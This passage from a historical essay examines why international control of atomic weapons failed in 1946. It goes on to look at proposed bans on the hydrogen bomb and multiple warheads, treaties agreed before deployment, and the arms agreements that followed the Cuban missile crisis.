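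By then the United States had proposed suspending the commission's work. Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of the Ukrainian Soviet republic, told the UN Security Council that the proposal was designed to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. The commission stopped meeting in the summer of 1949, shortly before the first Soviet test, and the General Assembly replaced it with a Disarmament Commission in January 1952. That month the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. This narrowed the disagreement over timing, but under its proposal the control agency still could not interfere in a country's domestic affairs.

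### Who would have to move first

Both plans would have ended with no country owning atomic bombs. They differed over the order in which each side would disclose its secrets, admit inspectors and give up weapons. The order mattered because either government might quit partway through. The table follows the sequence laid out by Barnard and colleagues and by Acheson's committee.

| Stage | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up |
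|---|---|---|
| The UN commission discusses the plan | The scientific information that other delegations need to understand it | Little or nothing |
| Governments ratify the plan, and the Authority starts with raw materials | Most of its remaining scientific secrets, what it knows about ore, and control of its mines | What it knows about its own ore, access for foreign geologists, and control of its mines |
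| The Authority moves into industrial production | Manufacturing know-how and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that make bomb material | Any similar plants it has built |
| The Authority takes over work on explosives | Bomb designs and, by the end, the bombs | Any weapons work of its own |

Acheson's committee estimated that the disclosures the United States would make in the first stage could save a well-equipped rival as much as a year on a five-year bomb program. Once the second stage began, the Soviet Union would have to let foreign geologists survey its territory and find out how much uranium it had.

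If the United States then pulled out, perhaps because Congress had changed its mind, it would still have its bombs, factories and bombers. It would also have gained a map of Soviet uranium, while the Soviet Union would have learned some physics. The consultants reassured Americans that the United States would be in a favorable position if the effort collapsed at any point during the transition, but that same advantage gave Moscow little reason to begin.

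Wallace made this criticism from inside the US government. In his view, Moscow held just "two cards" in the talks: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range aircraft and bases around half the globe. Washington was asking Moscow to show both cards at once, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game". Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

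Zaidi and Dafoe count the early survey among the central elements of Baruch's plan, but he inherited it from Barnard and colleagues. They put raw materials first because none of the Authority's other work would be safe until it controlled the ore. They also expected the United States to share what it knew about ore, but that was a smaller sacrifice for a country that already had the bomb. Acheson's committee had also declined to say when American bomb production would stop. Baruch added conditions and a harsher tone, but a gentler negotiator presenting the original report would have faced much the same objection.

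Gromyko's sequence of steps shifted the risk to the United States, which would have no bombs three months after the treaty took effect and still no reliable knowledge of what the Soviet Union was building.

Smaller, alternating steps might have helped. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs when the survey began, much as Stimson had suggested a halt in 1945. But it could have resumed production later, whereas a country that had shown foreigners its uranium deposits could not take that information back. American scientific disclosures would have been just as permanent, so each side had reason to offer reversible concessions and demand permanent ones.

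Staging, the order in which each side must act, is the strongest argument in this history for negotiating early, because there are fewer steps to arrange when nobody has a stockpile. Even then, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors.

### Why inspection was itself a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that limits on weapons are hard to agree on because inspections reveal more than whether a country is cheating. Governments often blame the risk that the other side will cheat, but the paper finds this explanation incomplete, because a country can prove its good faith by allowing inspections. A workable deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating, without revealing so much that the inspected country becomes easier to attack or coerce.

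They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then learns of the new weapon. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The chance that one period of cheating comes to light is therefore

λ + τ(1 − λ).

Suppose λ is 0.1. If the watching state relies on spies who would notice a hidden program one time in ten, the chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19 percent. If inspectors raise the detection rate to eight in ten, the chance of exposure rises to 82 percent.

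Exposure deters cheating only if the cheater has something to lose. For a deal without inspectors, Coe and Vaynman show that the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

S is the total gain from a deal compared with an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use that gain to reward restraint. W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapon, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of trying to arm. δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from being exposed, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

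In the model, more inspection makes cheating easier to catch, but it can also worsen the inspected state's prospects in a war or an arms race and improve the watching state's. Inspectors can identify targets, recruit agents and notice weaknesses. If they learn enough, the watching state may do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. When catching cheating requires more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow, no amount of inspection will produce an agreement.

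The Soviet Union in 1946 had good reason to worry that inspections would reveal military targets. American war planners knew so little about the country that they had great difficulty choosing targets there. Foreign geologists with a right to visit any region would have helped them.

Stalin's resistance to inspectors is therefore weak evidence that he planned to cheat. Coe and Vaynman describe how Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide. It thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The bomb program Stalin had already ordered is better evidence of his intentions.

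The Acheson–Lilienthal scheme eased the conflict a little. Because a national mine or plant would be illegal in itself, the Authority would need fewer inspectors, and the consultants hoped that the area open to them would shrink as geologists ruled out regions without ore. But the Authority would always keep the right to return to those regions. Summerscales notes that satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling later let countries watch nuclear activity from a distance. In 1946 there was no way to check without entering, which gives some support to waiting, apart from any argument about fear or parity.

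### How historians explain the failure

Much of the evidence against the American side comes from the historians Gregg Herken and Barton Bernstein, on whom Zaidi and Dafoe draw heavily. Baruch filled his staff with friends who knew little about atomic energy, and Truman soon regretted appointing him. Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and they gave up on international control once the Soviet Union rejected such a deal. Bernstein adds that in 1946 American scientists spent far more energy on keeping the military from controlling atomic energy at home than on examining the international plans. They might otherwise have examined the Acheson–Lilienthal Report more critically.

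Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and complained that the United States had worked through the UN instead of dealing directly with Soviet leaders.

If the poor offer was the main cause, the lesson has little to do with timing. In that case, a better plan and a more flexible negotiator could have succeeded in 1946, even though the bomb was already built and there was no crisis to frighten anyone. But Stalin might still have refused a better offer. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, but that doesn't show they would have let a foreign agency own their uranium mines.

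Holloway, Craig and Radchenko put more weight on Stalin. Holloway reads the cables of late 1946 as an effort to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. That required Moscow to criticize Baruch's plan and offer a reasonable-sounding alternative, whether or not it wanted an agreement. This explanation fits the sequence of events better. Stalin ordered his crash program ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so Baruch cannot have driven him to it. The Soviet delegation was also still insisting that a ban come first long after Baruch had left.

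It also weakens the claim that the plans failed because they were too ambitious, since Stalin would also have refused a more modest plan if it asked him to give up his bomb. A deal that let him keep building might have been possible, but Washington would have had little reason to want it.

Zaidi and Dafoe combine the two accounts, concluding that the failure was overdetermined. They add that staging and inspection would have been difficult even for governments that wanted to agree.

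Yet the obstacles were connected, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. American officials wanted to keep the bomb partly because they feared the Soviet army, and Stalin wanted one partly because the Americans had it. Removing one obstacle could have weakened others, so failure may have been less certain than a list of separate causes suggests. The case for acting early depends on this possibility, because it requires that much of Stalin's determination came from seeing the bomb in American hands and that he would have been less determined if asked to accept controls before then.

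### Five different worlds

Zaidi and Dafoe list five changes that might have made control possible. They call these changes distant counterfactuals because each would have required a very different world.

The first is a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, perhaps after Stalin's death. This would modestly support the act-early reading, because it would allow a deal while one country was still ahead. But it depends on who governs the weaker country, and nobody can schedule a change in leadership. Jane Vaynman later made a related argument, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible. If she is right, governments should have a proposal ready for such a moment.

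The second is less conflict over Europe and Asia, because the Soviet Union was less expansionist or the United States more tolerant of its expansion. This favors neither reading. Relations were better in 1944 than in 1946 because the two countries were fighting a common war against Germany, so the difference doesn't support an early approach. Relations between rivals can also improve after both have built the weapon.

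The third is parity in nuclear and conventional forces, which clearly favors waiting. Parity would remove Wallace's complaint about the two cards, but not the danger that inspectors would collect military secrets.

The fourth is leaders with much more foresight or much more fear of an arms race. Foresight supports acting early, because leaders who understood the danger in advance would not need a crisis to recognize it. Fear could support either acting early or waiting, depending on whether warnings alone could have produced it in 1945.

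The last is a successful American strike on the Soviet bomb program, or some other way of forcing it to stop. This would have meant acting early, by coercion instead of consent, and quite a few people proposed it at the time.

### Ultimatums and preventive war

Between 1945 and 1949 the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. So did some civilians. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham wanted to destroy the Communist state by subversion, and by air strikes on military targets if that failed. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow rejected an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was close to the pacifists, called for threatening war. Someone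 who heard one of his speeches remembered him urging an attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

Those who wanted to threaten Stalin and those who wanted to bargain with him through an early treaty agreed that the American atomic monopoly would end, that a world with two atomic powers would be far more dangerous, and that there was little time to prevent it.

The United States was poorly equipped to carry out such a threat. It had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic facilities were widely scattered, and American planners knew too little about their locations. A limited strike would probably have started a general war. The United States had sent most of its army home, and its planners expected the Soviet Union to overrun much of Europe and hold it for at least a year.

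Attacking the Soviet Union also had little political support. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate the country's principles. Many in the administration believed they could contain Soviet expansion with alliances and economic aid. Confidence in the American nuclear lead also made war seem unnecessary, just as it had made a treaty seem less urgent. Some policymakers were so sure of the lead that they opposed a program to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

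Public support for preventive war did not grow much until after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike might have become a realistic option earlier if officials had been more alarmed and had known where the Soviet facilities were. The first stage of the American control plan would have helped officials locate those facilities.

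## Attempts to limit weapons that had not yet been built

The plans of 1946 came after the atomic bomb had been built, so their failure does not show whether a ban agreed in advance would have worked. Governments have had other chances to try such a ban. If timing determines whether arms control succeeds, limits agreed before anyone has built a weapon should fare better than limits sought afterward. The hydrogen bomb is the closest comparison, because many of the same people were involved and they discussed a limit before the weapon existed.

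### The Fermi–Rabi proposal and Truman's decision

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and a hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse light ones. In the autumn of 1949, nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet atomic test that August, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort as large as the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, a group chaired by Oppenheimer.

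The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted American effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Its members expected the bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs. Because the fuel was cheap and designers could keep adding more, only the difficulty of carrying the bomb would limit its size. All eight members present hoped to avoid developing it. Six wanted the United States to renounce it whatever the Soviet Union did, and argued that atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The same report called for work on atomic bombs for tactical use, so the members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

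The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop or build it, but they made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They thought the United States would very probably detect a rival's test even without inspectors.

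The commissioners, divided three to two against the weapon, passed the question to Truman. Their memorandum, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), described a bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. McGeorge Bundy reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman asked three men for advice: Acheson, by then secretary of state; Lilienthal, the commission's chairman; and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Moscow would follow an American example of restraint. On January 31, 1950, the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when told that they could, he said "we have no choice".

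Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he had, which were to race or to abstain alone. Nobody offered him a mutual ban. Bundy found no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to elaborate on their idea, and no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. Secrecy was partly to blame, as in 1944, and so was the American plan of 1946. Oppenheimer warned George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, that any proposal less binding than the existing one would stir up too much dissent to win approval in time. The 1946 plan had already failed, but Washington could not respectably offer anything less. This supports the step-by-step reading's complaint about ambition, because the large proposal was now obstructing a small one.

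### A ban without inspectors

The committee believed that only an actual explosion could show whether a design worked, and that a working model might take many tests. A government therefore could not rely on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested. The United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. Bundy's version of the Fermi–Rabi idea, whose details he admits come from hindsight, would have banned any thermonuclear test large enough to send debris into the international atmosphere. Both countries could have continued their theoretical work. Verifying the ban would not have required foreigners to enter the Soviet Union, so it would have avoided the conflict between inspection and secrecy that had hampered the plans of 1946.

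Negotiators would still have struggled to define a thermonuclear test. Oppenheimer's committee strongly favored "boosted" atomic bombs, which contain a little fusion fuel to increase their power. *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction* (Goncharov, 1997) describes two American tests of 1951 that would have been hard to classify. One was of a boosted bomb, and the other used a large atomic explosion to ignite a small amount of fusion fuel. A treaty that allowed such experiments would have let each side learn a good deal about the forbidden weapon, but prohibiting them would have interfered with atomic bombs that both governments wanted.

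Cheating would also have been detected late, since a successful test would reveal the violation and the weapon together. The ban was safe only if the other side had time to respond. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later worked through a bad case in which the United States did nothing until the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953. If it had then taken as long as it actually did after Truman's decision, it would have tested its first full-scale device in April 1956, about five months after the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb. York thought an alarmed country would have moved faster. The United States would meanwhile have had far more atomic bombs, and in November 1952 it tested a fission bomb forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Bundy finds York convincing on the technical point but doubts that any president could have survived the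 political damage.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

By 1952 the hydrogen bomb looked much more feasible. Calculations in 1950 had shown that the original design would fail, but in March 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam described a new one, and Los Alamos prepared to test it on November 1, 1952. In the spring of 1952, Acheson appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired and which included Vannevar Bush.

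At a meeting on May 6, Bush suggested that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Such a deal would show, without inspections on Soviet territory, whether the Soviet Union kept its word. Bush called this an illustration and did not want it treated as a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, objected that an agreement without inspection would suggest that inspection was unnecessary, when the United States had been insisting that it must come first.

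The panel then recommended postponing the test and seeking a ban. Its members argued that a successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible. They also thought hydrogen bombs might benefit the Soviet Union more, because the United States and its allies had more large targets to lose. Bush did not want an outgoing administration to make so large a commitment days before an election. Paul Nitze, who had taken over Kennan's job, replied that the Soviet Union could use a ban to catch up and then break it, and that monitoring from a distance might not always work.

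*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) reports that the panel found no support in Washington. Acheson and the defense secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the recommendation in October, and Truman never saw it. The test went ahead on schedule and yielded ten megatons.

In 1949, most of the commissioners and all the advisers at the October meeting had opposed an all-out program. But by 1952 Henry Smyth, a commissioner who had been against the weapon, was considering how to exploit the test psychologically. Bundy writes that the program's technical success and political backing had made it irresistible. This is good evidence for the case for acting early, because the United States became firmly committed to the program before anyone had a hydrogen bomb.

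### What the Soviet Union was already doing

Bundy argues that a ban could have kept hydrogen bombs out of the world only if it came before the first test, a period he calls "then or never." He was not a detached observer, since he had been the 1952 panel's secretary, and he wrote before historians had seen much of the Soviet record.

That record shows that Soviet work began earlier than Truman's advisers could have known. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* describes a group of theorists working on the problem from June 1946. In March 1948 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design. Stalin received a translation in April, and on June 10 his government ordered its weapons laboratory to investigate whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. That autumn, at least a year before the American advisers met, Andrei Sakharov conceived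 a different design, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which became the basis of the bomb tested in 1953. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) adds that Moscow made the work a high priority after its atomic test in August 1949.

Early research does not by itself undermine Bundy's case, because a test ban would have allowed such research. The Soviet orders were also partly a response to the United States, since Stalin's government took the Fuchs papers as evidence that the Americans might be close to a major advance. If Moscow had believed that an American halt was real, it might have felt less urgency.

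The Soviet program had more than stolen plans. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote that a Soviet program based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure" as the American one (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Sakharov's layered design offered another route, so a ban would have required Stalin to give up a promising Soviet idea. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He was describing a one-sided halt, and a reciprocal ban with monitoring would have been a different offer. Even so, he knew the program from the inside, and his opinion makes Soviet acceptance in 1950 hard to imagine. Bundy himself doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed.

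The 1952 proposal is a useful counterfactual partly because even a short postponement would have left the question to Eisenhower and Stalin's successors. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test. Nobody in Washington could have planned on his death. The new Soviet leaders went ahead with their own test that August, though nobody had asked them to consider holding off.

### Four agreements that came before deployment

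Governments did agree on several other limits before any country had deployed what they prohibited.

| Agreement | What it forbids | Demand for the weapon or activity | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests in Antarctica, and any nuclear explosion there | Low. The continent is far from any likely target. | Observers may enter any station at any time, and aircraft may fly over it. |
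| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Low for bombs kept in orbit, because missiles were cheaper and more accurate | Countries can track launches and satellites but have no right to inspect them. They may visit installations on the Moon. |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | The same kinds of weapons fixed to the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from shore | Low. Submarines could carry the missiles and also move. | Ships may observe, and governments can take suspicions to the UN Security Council. |
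| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Moderate. Several armies had looked into them, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. | No inspections. Injured soldiers would be evidence of use. |

The Antarctic Treaty has the strongest inspection rules of the four. The Soviet Union accepted foreign observers there thirteen years after refusing them at home, because polar research stations held few military secrets. American observers made their first inspections in 1964. The treaty did settle some real worries, since seven countries claimed territory and in 1952 Argentine sailors had fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The signatories froze the claims and banned military bases, and so avoided a contest that none of them much wanted.

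The Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit but left room for a close substitute. The Soviet Union was developing a missile that would put a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit, so it could approach the United States from the south, where there was little radar coverage. American officials revealed tests of the missile in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, and said the tests did not violate it. The Soviet Union later deployed the system. Interest in a banned weapon can also return. In 2024, US officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

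In the seabed talks, the Soviet Union first proposed to ban all military uses of the ocean floor. The United States refused because it relied on underwater listening devices to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction, which neither side had on the seabed, and still allows the listening devices.

Blinding lasers were further along than the other weapons in the table. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to attack enemy sensors but could also have damaged eyes. The Pentagon canceled it the same autumn that delegates adopted the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for the ban by describing what the weapon would do to its victims. The protocol is narrow, since it still allows countries to develop such lasers and does not cover blindness that results incidentally from attacks on optical equipment.

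These agreements support the act-early reading less than their dates suggest. The space and seabed treaties followed the Cuban missile crisis, so they also fit the step-by-step reading, and the laser ban came after the Cold War. Only the Antarctic Treaty came before the crisis. It shows that rivals can accept full inspection without first going through a near-disaster together, at least where they have little to hide.

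### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targeted warheads can strike several places. In the 1960s American planners wanted such missiles so that they could overwhelm Soviet defenses and cover more targets without buying more launchers. The United States first flight-tested the missiles on August 16, 1968. Well before deployment, opponents warned that the missiles would set off a new round of the arms race.

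A ban on multiple-warhead missiles looked verifiable at that stage for much the same reason as a ban on hydrogen bombs. A government would not trust the system without flight tests, and radar could detect a missile releasing several warheads in flight. Once testing was over, satellites could count missile silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so a ban agreed after that point would have needed inspectors.

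The United States and the Soviet Union nearly began talks in time. They planned to announce negotiations on August 21, 1968, five days after the first American flight tests, but Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia the night before, and the talks did not open until November 1969. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of strategic weapons. That month the American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deployment, which would have preserved the US technical lead. Their proposal included on-site inspection, which they had every reason to expect Moscow to reject. The Soviet negotiators offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have given their country time to catch up, and no outsider could have verified the production ban.

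The United States deployed its first missiles with multiple warheads in June 1970. The May 1972 agreement on offensive weapons capped launchers but not warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and soon deployed them. During the 1970s the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled, although the number of missiles hardly changed. Henry Kissinger, who had managed the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads in 1969 and 1970. In 1993 the United States and Russia agreed to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but that treaty never took effect.

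This case fits neither reading well. Talks began before the weapon was deployed, as they should under the act-early reading. The rivals had also been through the Cuban crisis and were close to parity in missiles, as the step-by-step reading requires, yet they still failed to agree. An advocate of acting early can answer that the talks did not start until fifteen months after the first flight tests. Defenders of the step-by-step approach can reply that only one side had tested the new technology, so parity in missiles did not extend to it. Both answers are reasonable, and both imply that the date of a negotiation matters less than who would lose by stopping at that moment.

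### Does early agreement work only for weapons nobody wants?

One objection to acting early is that governments give up weapons in advance only when the weapons have little military value, and much of this history fits it. Governments banned nuclear launchers on the seabed, which were worse than submarines, and nuclear bombs in orbit, which were worse than missiles on the ground. They did not ban hydrogen bombs or multiple warheads, which offered large advantages. The objection also fits an older case. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. An American delegate, William Crozier, had argued for the time limit because balloons were then too hard to steer to be useful but might improve. When the declaration came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Russia did not sign.

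A weapon's value to a country comes partly from having built it. Once a country has a force, it has officers trained to use it, factories that depend on it and war plans that assume it. Before then, the weapon's value may be quite uncertain. Oppenheimer's committee could not say whether a hydrogen bomb would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs, and Conant thought it was the wrong answer to the Soviet threat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued mainly that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have one when the United States did not. A ban that both sides kept would have removed this reason to build one.

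Once the hydrogen bomb existed, even a president could not easily stop its testing. In March 1954, a huge American test spread radioactive fallout over Japanese fishermen and caused an international outcry. Eisenhower considered a joint halt to testing with the Soviet Union. Galison and Bernstein recount that Strauss, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs opposed it, and Eisenhower reluctantly gave way. Both countries also kept adding multiple warheads to their missiles after the 1972 limits on missile defenses had removed much of the original need for them, which was to overwhelm those defenses.

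The reply is persuasive about why weapons become harder to give up, but it does not fully answer the objection. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs wanted the hydrogen bomb, and military planners wanted multiple warheads, before anyone had built a force around either. They could already see what the weapons would do. Likewise, there may have been no force on the seabed because one would have had little value, since a navy with good submarines had no reason to build it. Acting early can remove the value that comes from habit and from fear of falling behind, but not the advantage that planners expect to have over a rival, and this expectation was strong in both failures.

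### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison includes the four agreements because they became law and the two failures because the weapons became important. Other cases are easy to miss, including the many weapon ideas that governments dropped without signing anything and some proposed bans that never got beyond a memo. We therefore cannot work out how often early bans succeed by counting successes and failures among six famous cases.

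The cases are also related, since the space treaty borrowed from the Antarctic one, the seabed treaty followed the same model, and the United States and the Soviet Union dominated most of the negotiations. Compliance is hard to interpret. No country is known to have put nuclear weapons on the seabed, but perhaps none would have without a treaty. The judgment that a banned weapon had little value also relies partly on hindsight. A fairer test would use what military planners wrote about the weapon before the talks began and would include weapons that nobody tried to ban.

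The evidence about verification is less vulnerable to these problems because it concerns how the weapons were developed and doesn't depend on counting treaties. Both the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads required tests that a rival could observe from outside. A ban on those tests could have been checked without inspectors, but it could have prevented the weapons only if it took effect before the tests succeeded.

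## The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements that followed

Most of the support for the step-by-step reading comes from the ten years after October 1962. Before then, the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated over atomic weapons for sixteen years and signed almost nothing. They came close to nuclear war over Cuba, and within a year they had signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. They signed more agreements in 1968 and 1972. Historians disagree about how much of this the crisis caused.

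### October 1962

On October 16, Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He announced the discovery and a naval blockade on October 22. Six days later, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles under UN supervision. According to the Wilson Center, the United States agreed in return to lift the blockade and promised not to attack Cuba.

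The two sides also made a secret bargain. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, but that the president could not say so in public. Khrushchev recorded the arrangement in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy made the ambassador take the letter back because it put a trade in writing.

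On October 27, the worst day of the crisis, Kennedy warned Khrushchev that continuing it would lead to "a grave risk to the peace of the world", in a letter that Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes. The same day brought three incidents that neither leader had planned: Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American ships hunted a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

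### What the agreements limited

The first agreement created a hotline between Washington and Moscow. The crisis had shown how slowly messages traveled. At 4:43 p.m. on October 26, a messenger brought the American embassy in Moscow a letter from Khrushchev. The embassy's cable to Washington, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is timed at 7 p.m.

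| Agreement | What it limited | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (June 1963) | Nothing. It sped up communication. | All weapons |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (August 1963) | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Underground tests, unless debris crossed a border |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Existing arsenals, apart from a promise to negotiate with no deadline |
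| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Missile defenses, to two sites a side with 100 interceptors each | Offensive missiles |
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, for five years | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and several other countries with nuclear programs refused to join. Carl Robichaud, who directs nuclear security grants at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that the early treaty was like a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier."

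None of these agreements capped warheads. The figures below are rounded estimates of each country's whole stockpile, and the Soviet ones are less certain.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | About 170 | First test in August |
| 1962 | About 25,500 | About 3,300 |
| 1972 | About 26,500 | About 14,500 |
| 1986, the combined peak | About 23,000 | At least 40,000 |

The United States and the Soviet Union had more than twice as many warheads in 1986 as during the crisis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) finds that the test ban even helped them develop new weapons, because it made underground testing routine.

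Whether the agreements of 1963–1972 succeeded depends on the standard used. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, counts nuclear cooperation as successful if two great powers reach an agreement and keep it. The agreements did well on that measure but, unlike the plans of 1946, they did not attempt to abolish nuclear weapons.

### The case that fear produced the agreements

Both leaders connected the crisis with arms control as soon as it ended. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* prints their messages of October 28, in which Khrushchev asked to continue discussing disarmament and Kennedy hoped for progress "as we step back from danger". Kennedy wanted to give priority to a test ban and to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which became the subjects of the treaties of 1963 and 1968. In the private letter about Turkey, Khrushchev warned that the crisis "may repeat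 again" and that the two governments could not put off dealing with its causes. Because the letter was not meant for the public, it is better evidence of fear than his speeches are.

Khrushchev changed his position on inspections after the crisis. In late 1961 the Soviet Union had stopped accepting any foreign inspections under a test ban. On December 19, 1962, he told Kennedy that with the Cuban crisis over they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and he offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The two sides reached a treaty within ten months of the crisis, after nearly five years of talks.

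This sequence fits the argument in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) that rivals can change their beliefs through experience, and that this helps explain the rules they come to observe. Nye distinguishes between leaders who find better means to their old goals and leaders who reconsider the goals. After the crisis, both governments still wanted to prevail over each other, but they gave more weight to avoiding a war neither had intended. However, Nye finds different degrees of learning in five areas of the nuclear relationship, a pattern that a single shock in 1962 does not easily explain.

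### A test ban was already close

In 1954, eight years before the crisis, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) credits the idea of a test ban to Nehru and the non-nuclear countries that supported his proposal. It also says the crisis made the test ban treaty possible.

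Formal talks began in 1958. The Soviet Union announced in March that it was halting its tests, and that summer American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three governments then stopped testing while they negotiated, and the moratorium held for nearly three years.

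By the spring of 1960, as Burr and Montford recount, the negotiators had agreed on most of a treaty. It would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which would have been subject to a moratorium. The leaders were to settle the two remaining issues, the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections, at a summit in Paris in May.

The two sides came close again just before the crisis. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a letter of September 28, Khrushchev said he was ready to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, provided everyone also refrained from underground tests for five years while they negotiated. Kennedy replied on October 8, eight days before he learned about the missiles. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he said they were "within striking distance" of such a treaty, but he objected to the link with underground tests.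 He suggested finishing by January 1, 1963.

Khrushchev may not have been sincere. Soviet ships were already taking missiles to Cuba when he wrote, and he had reason to keep Washington calm. But his offer closely resembled the terms his negotiators had nearly accepted in 1960, so he didn't invent it for the occasion.

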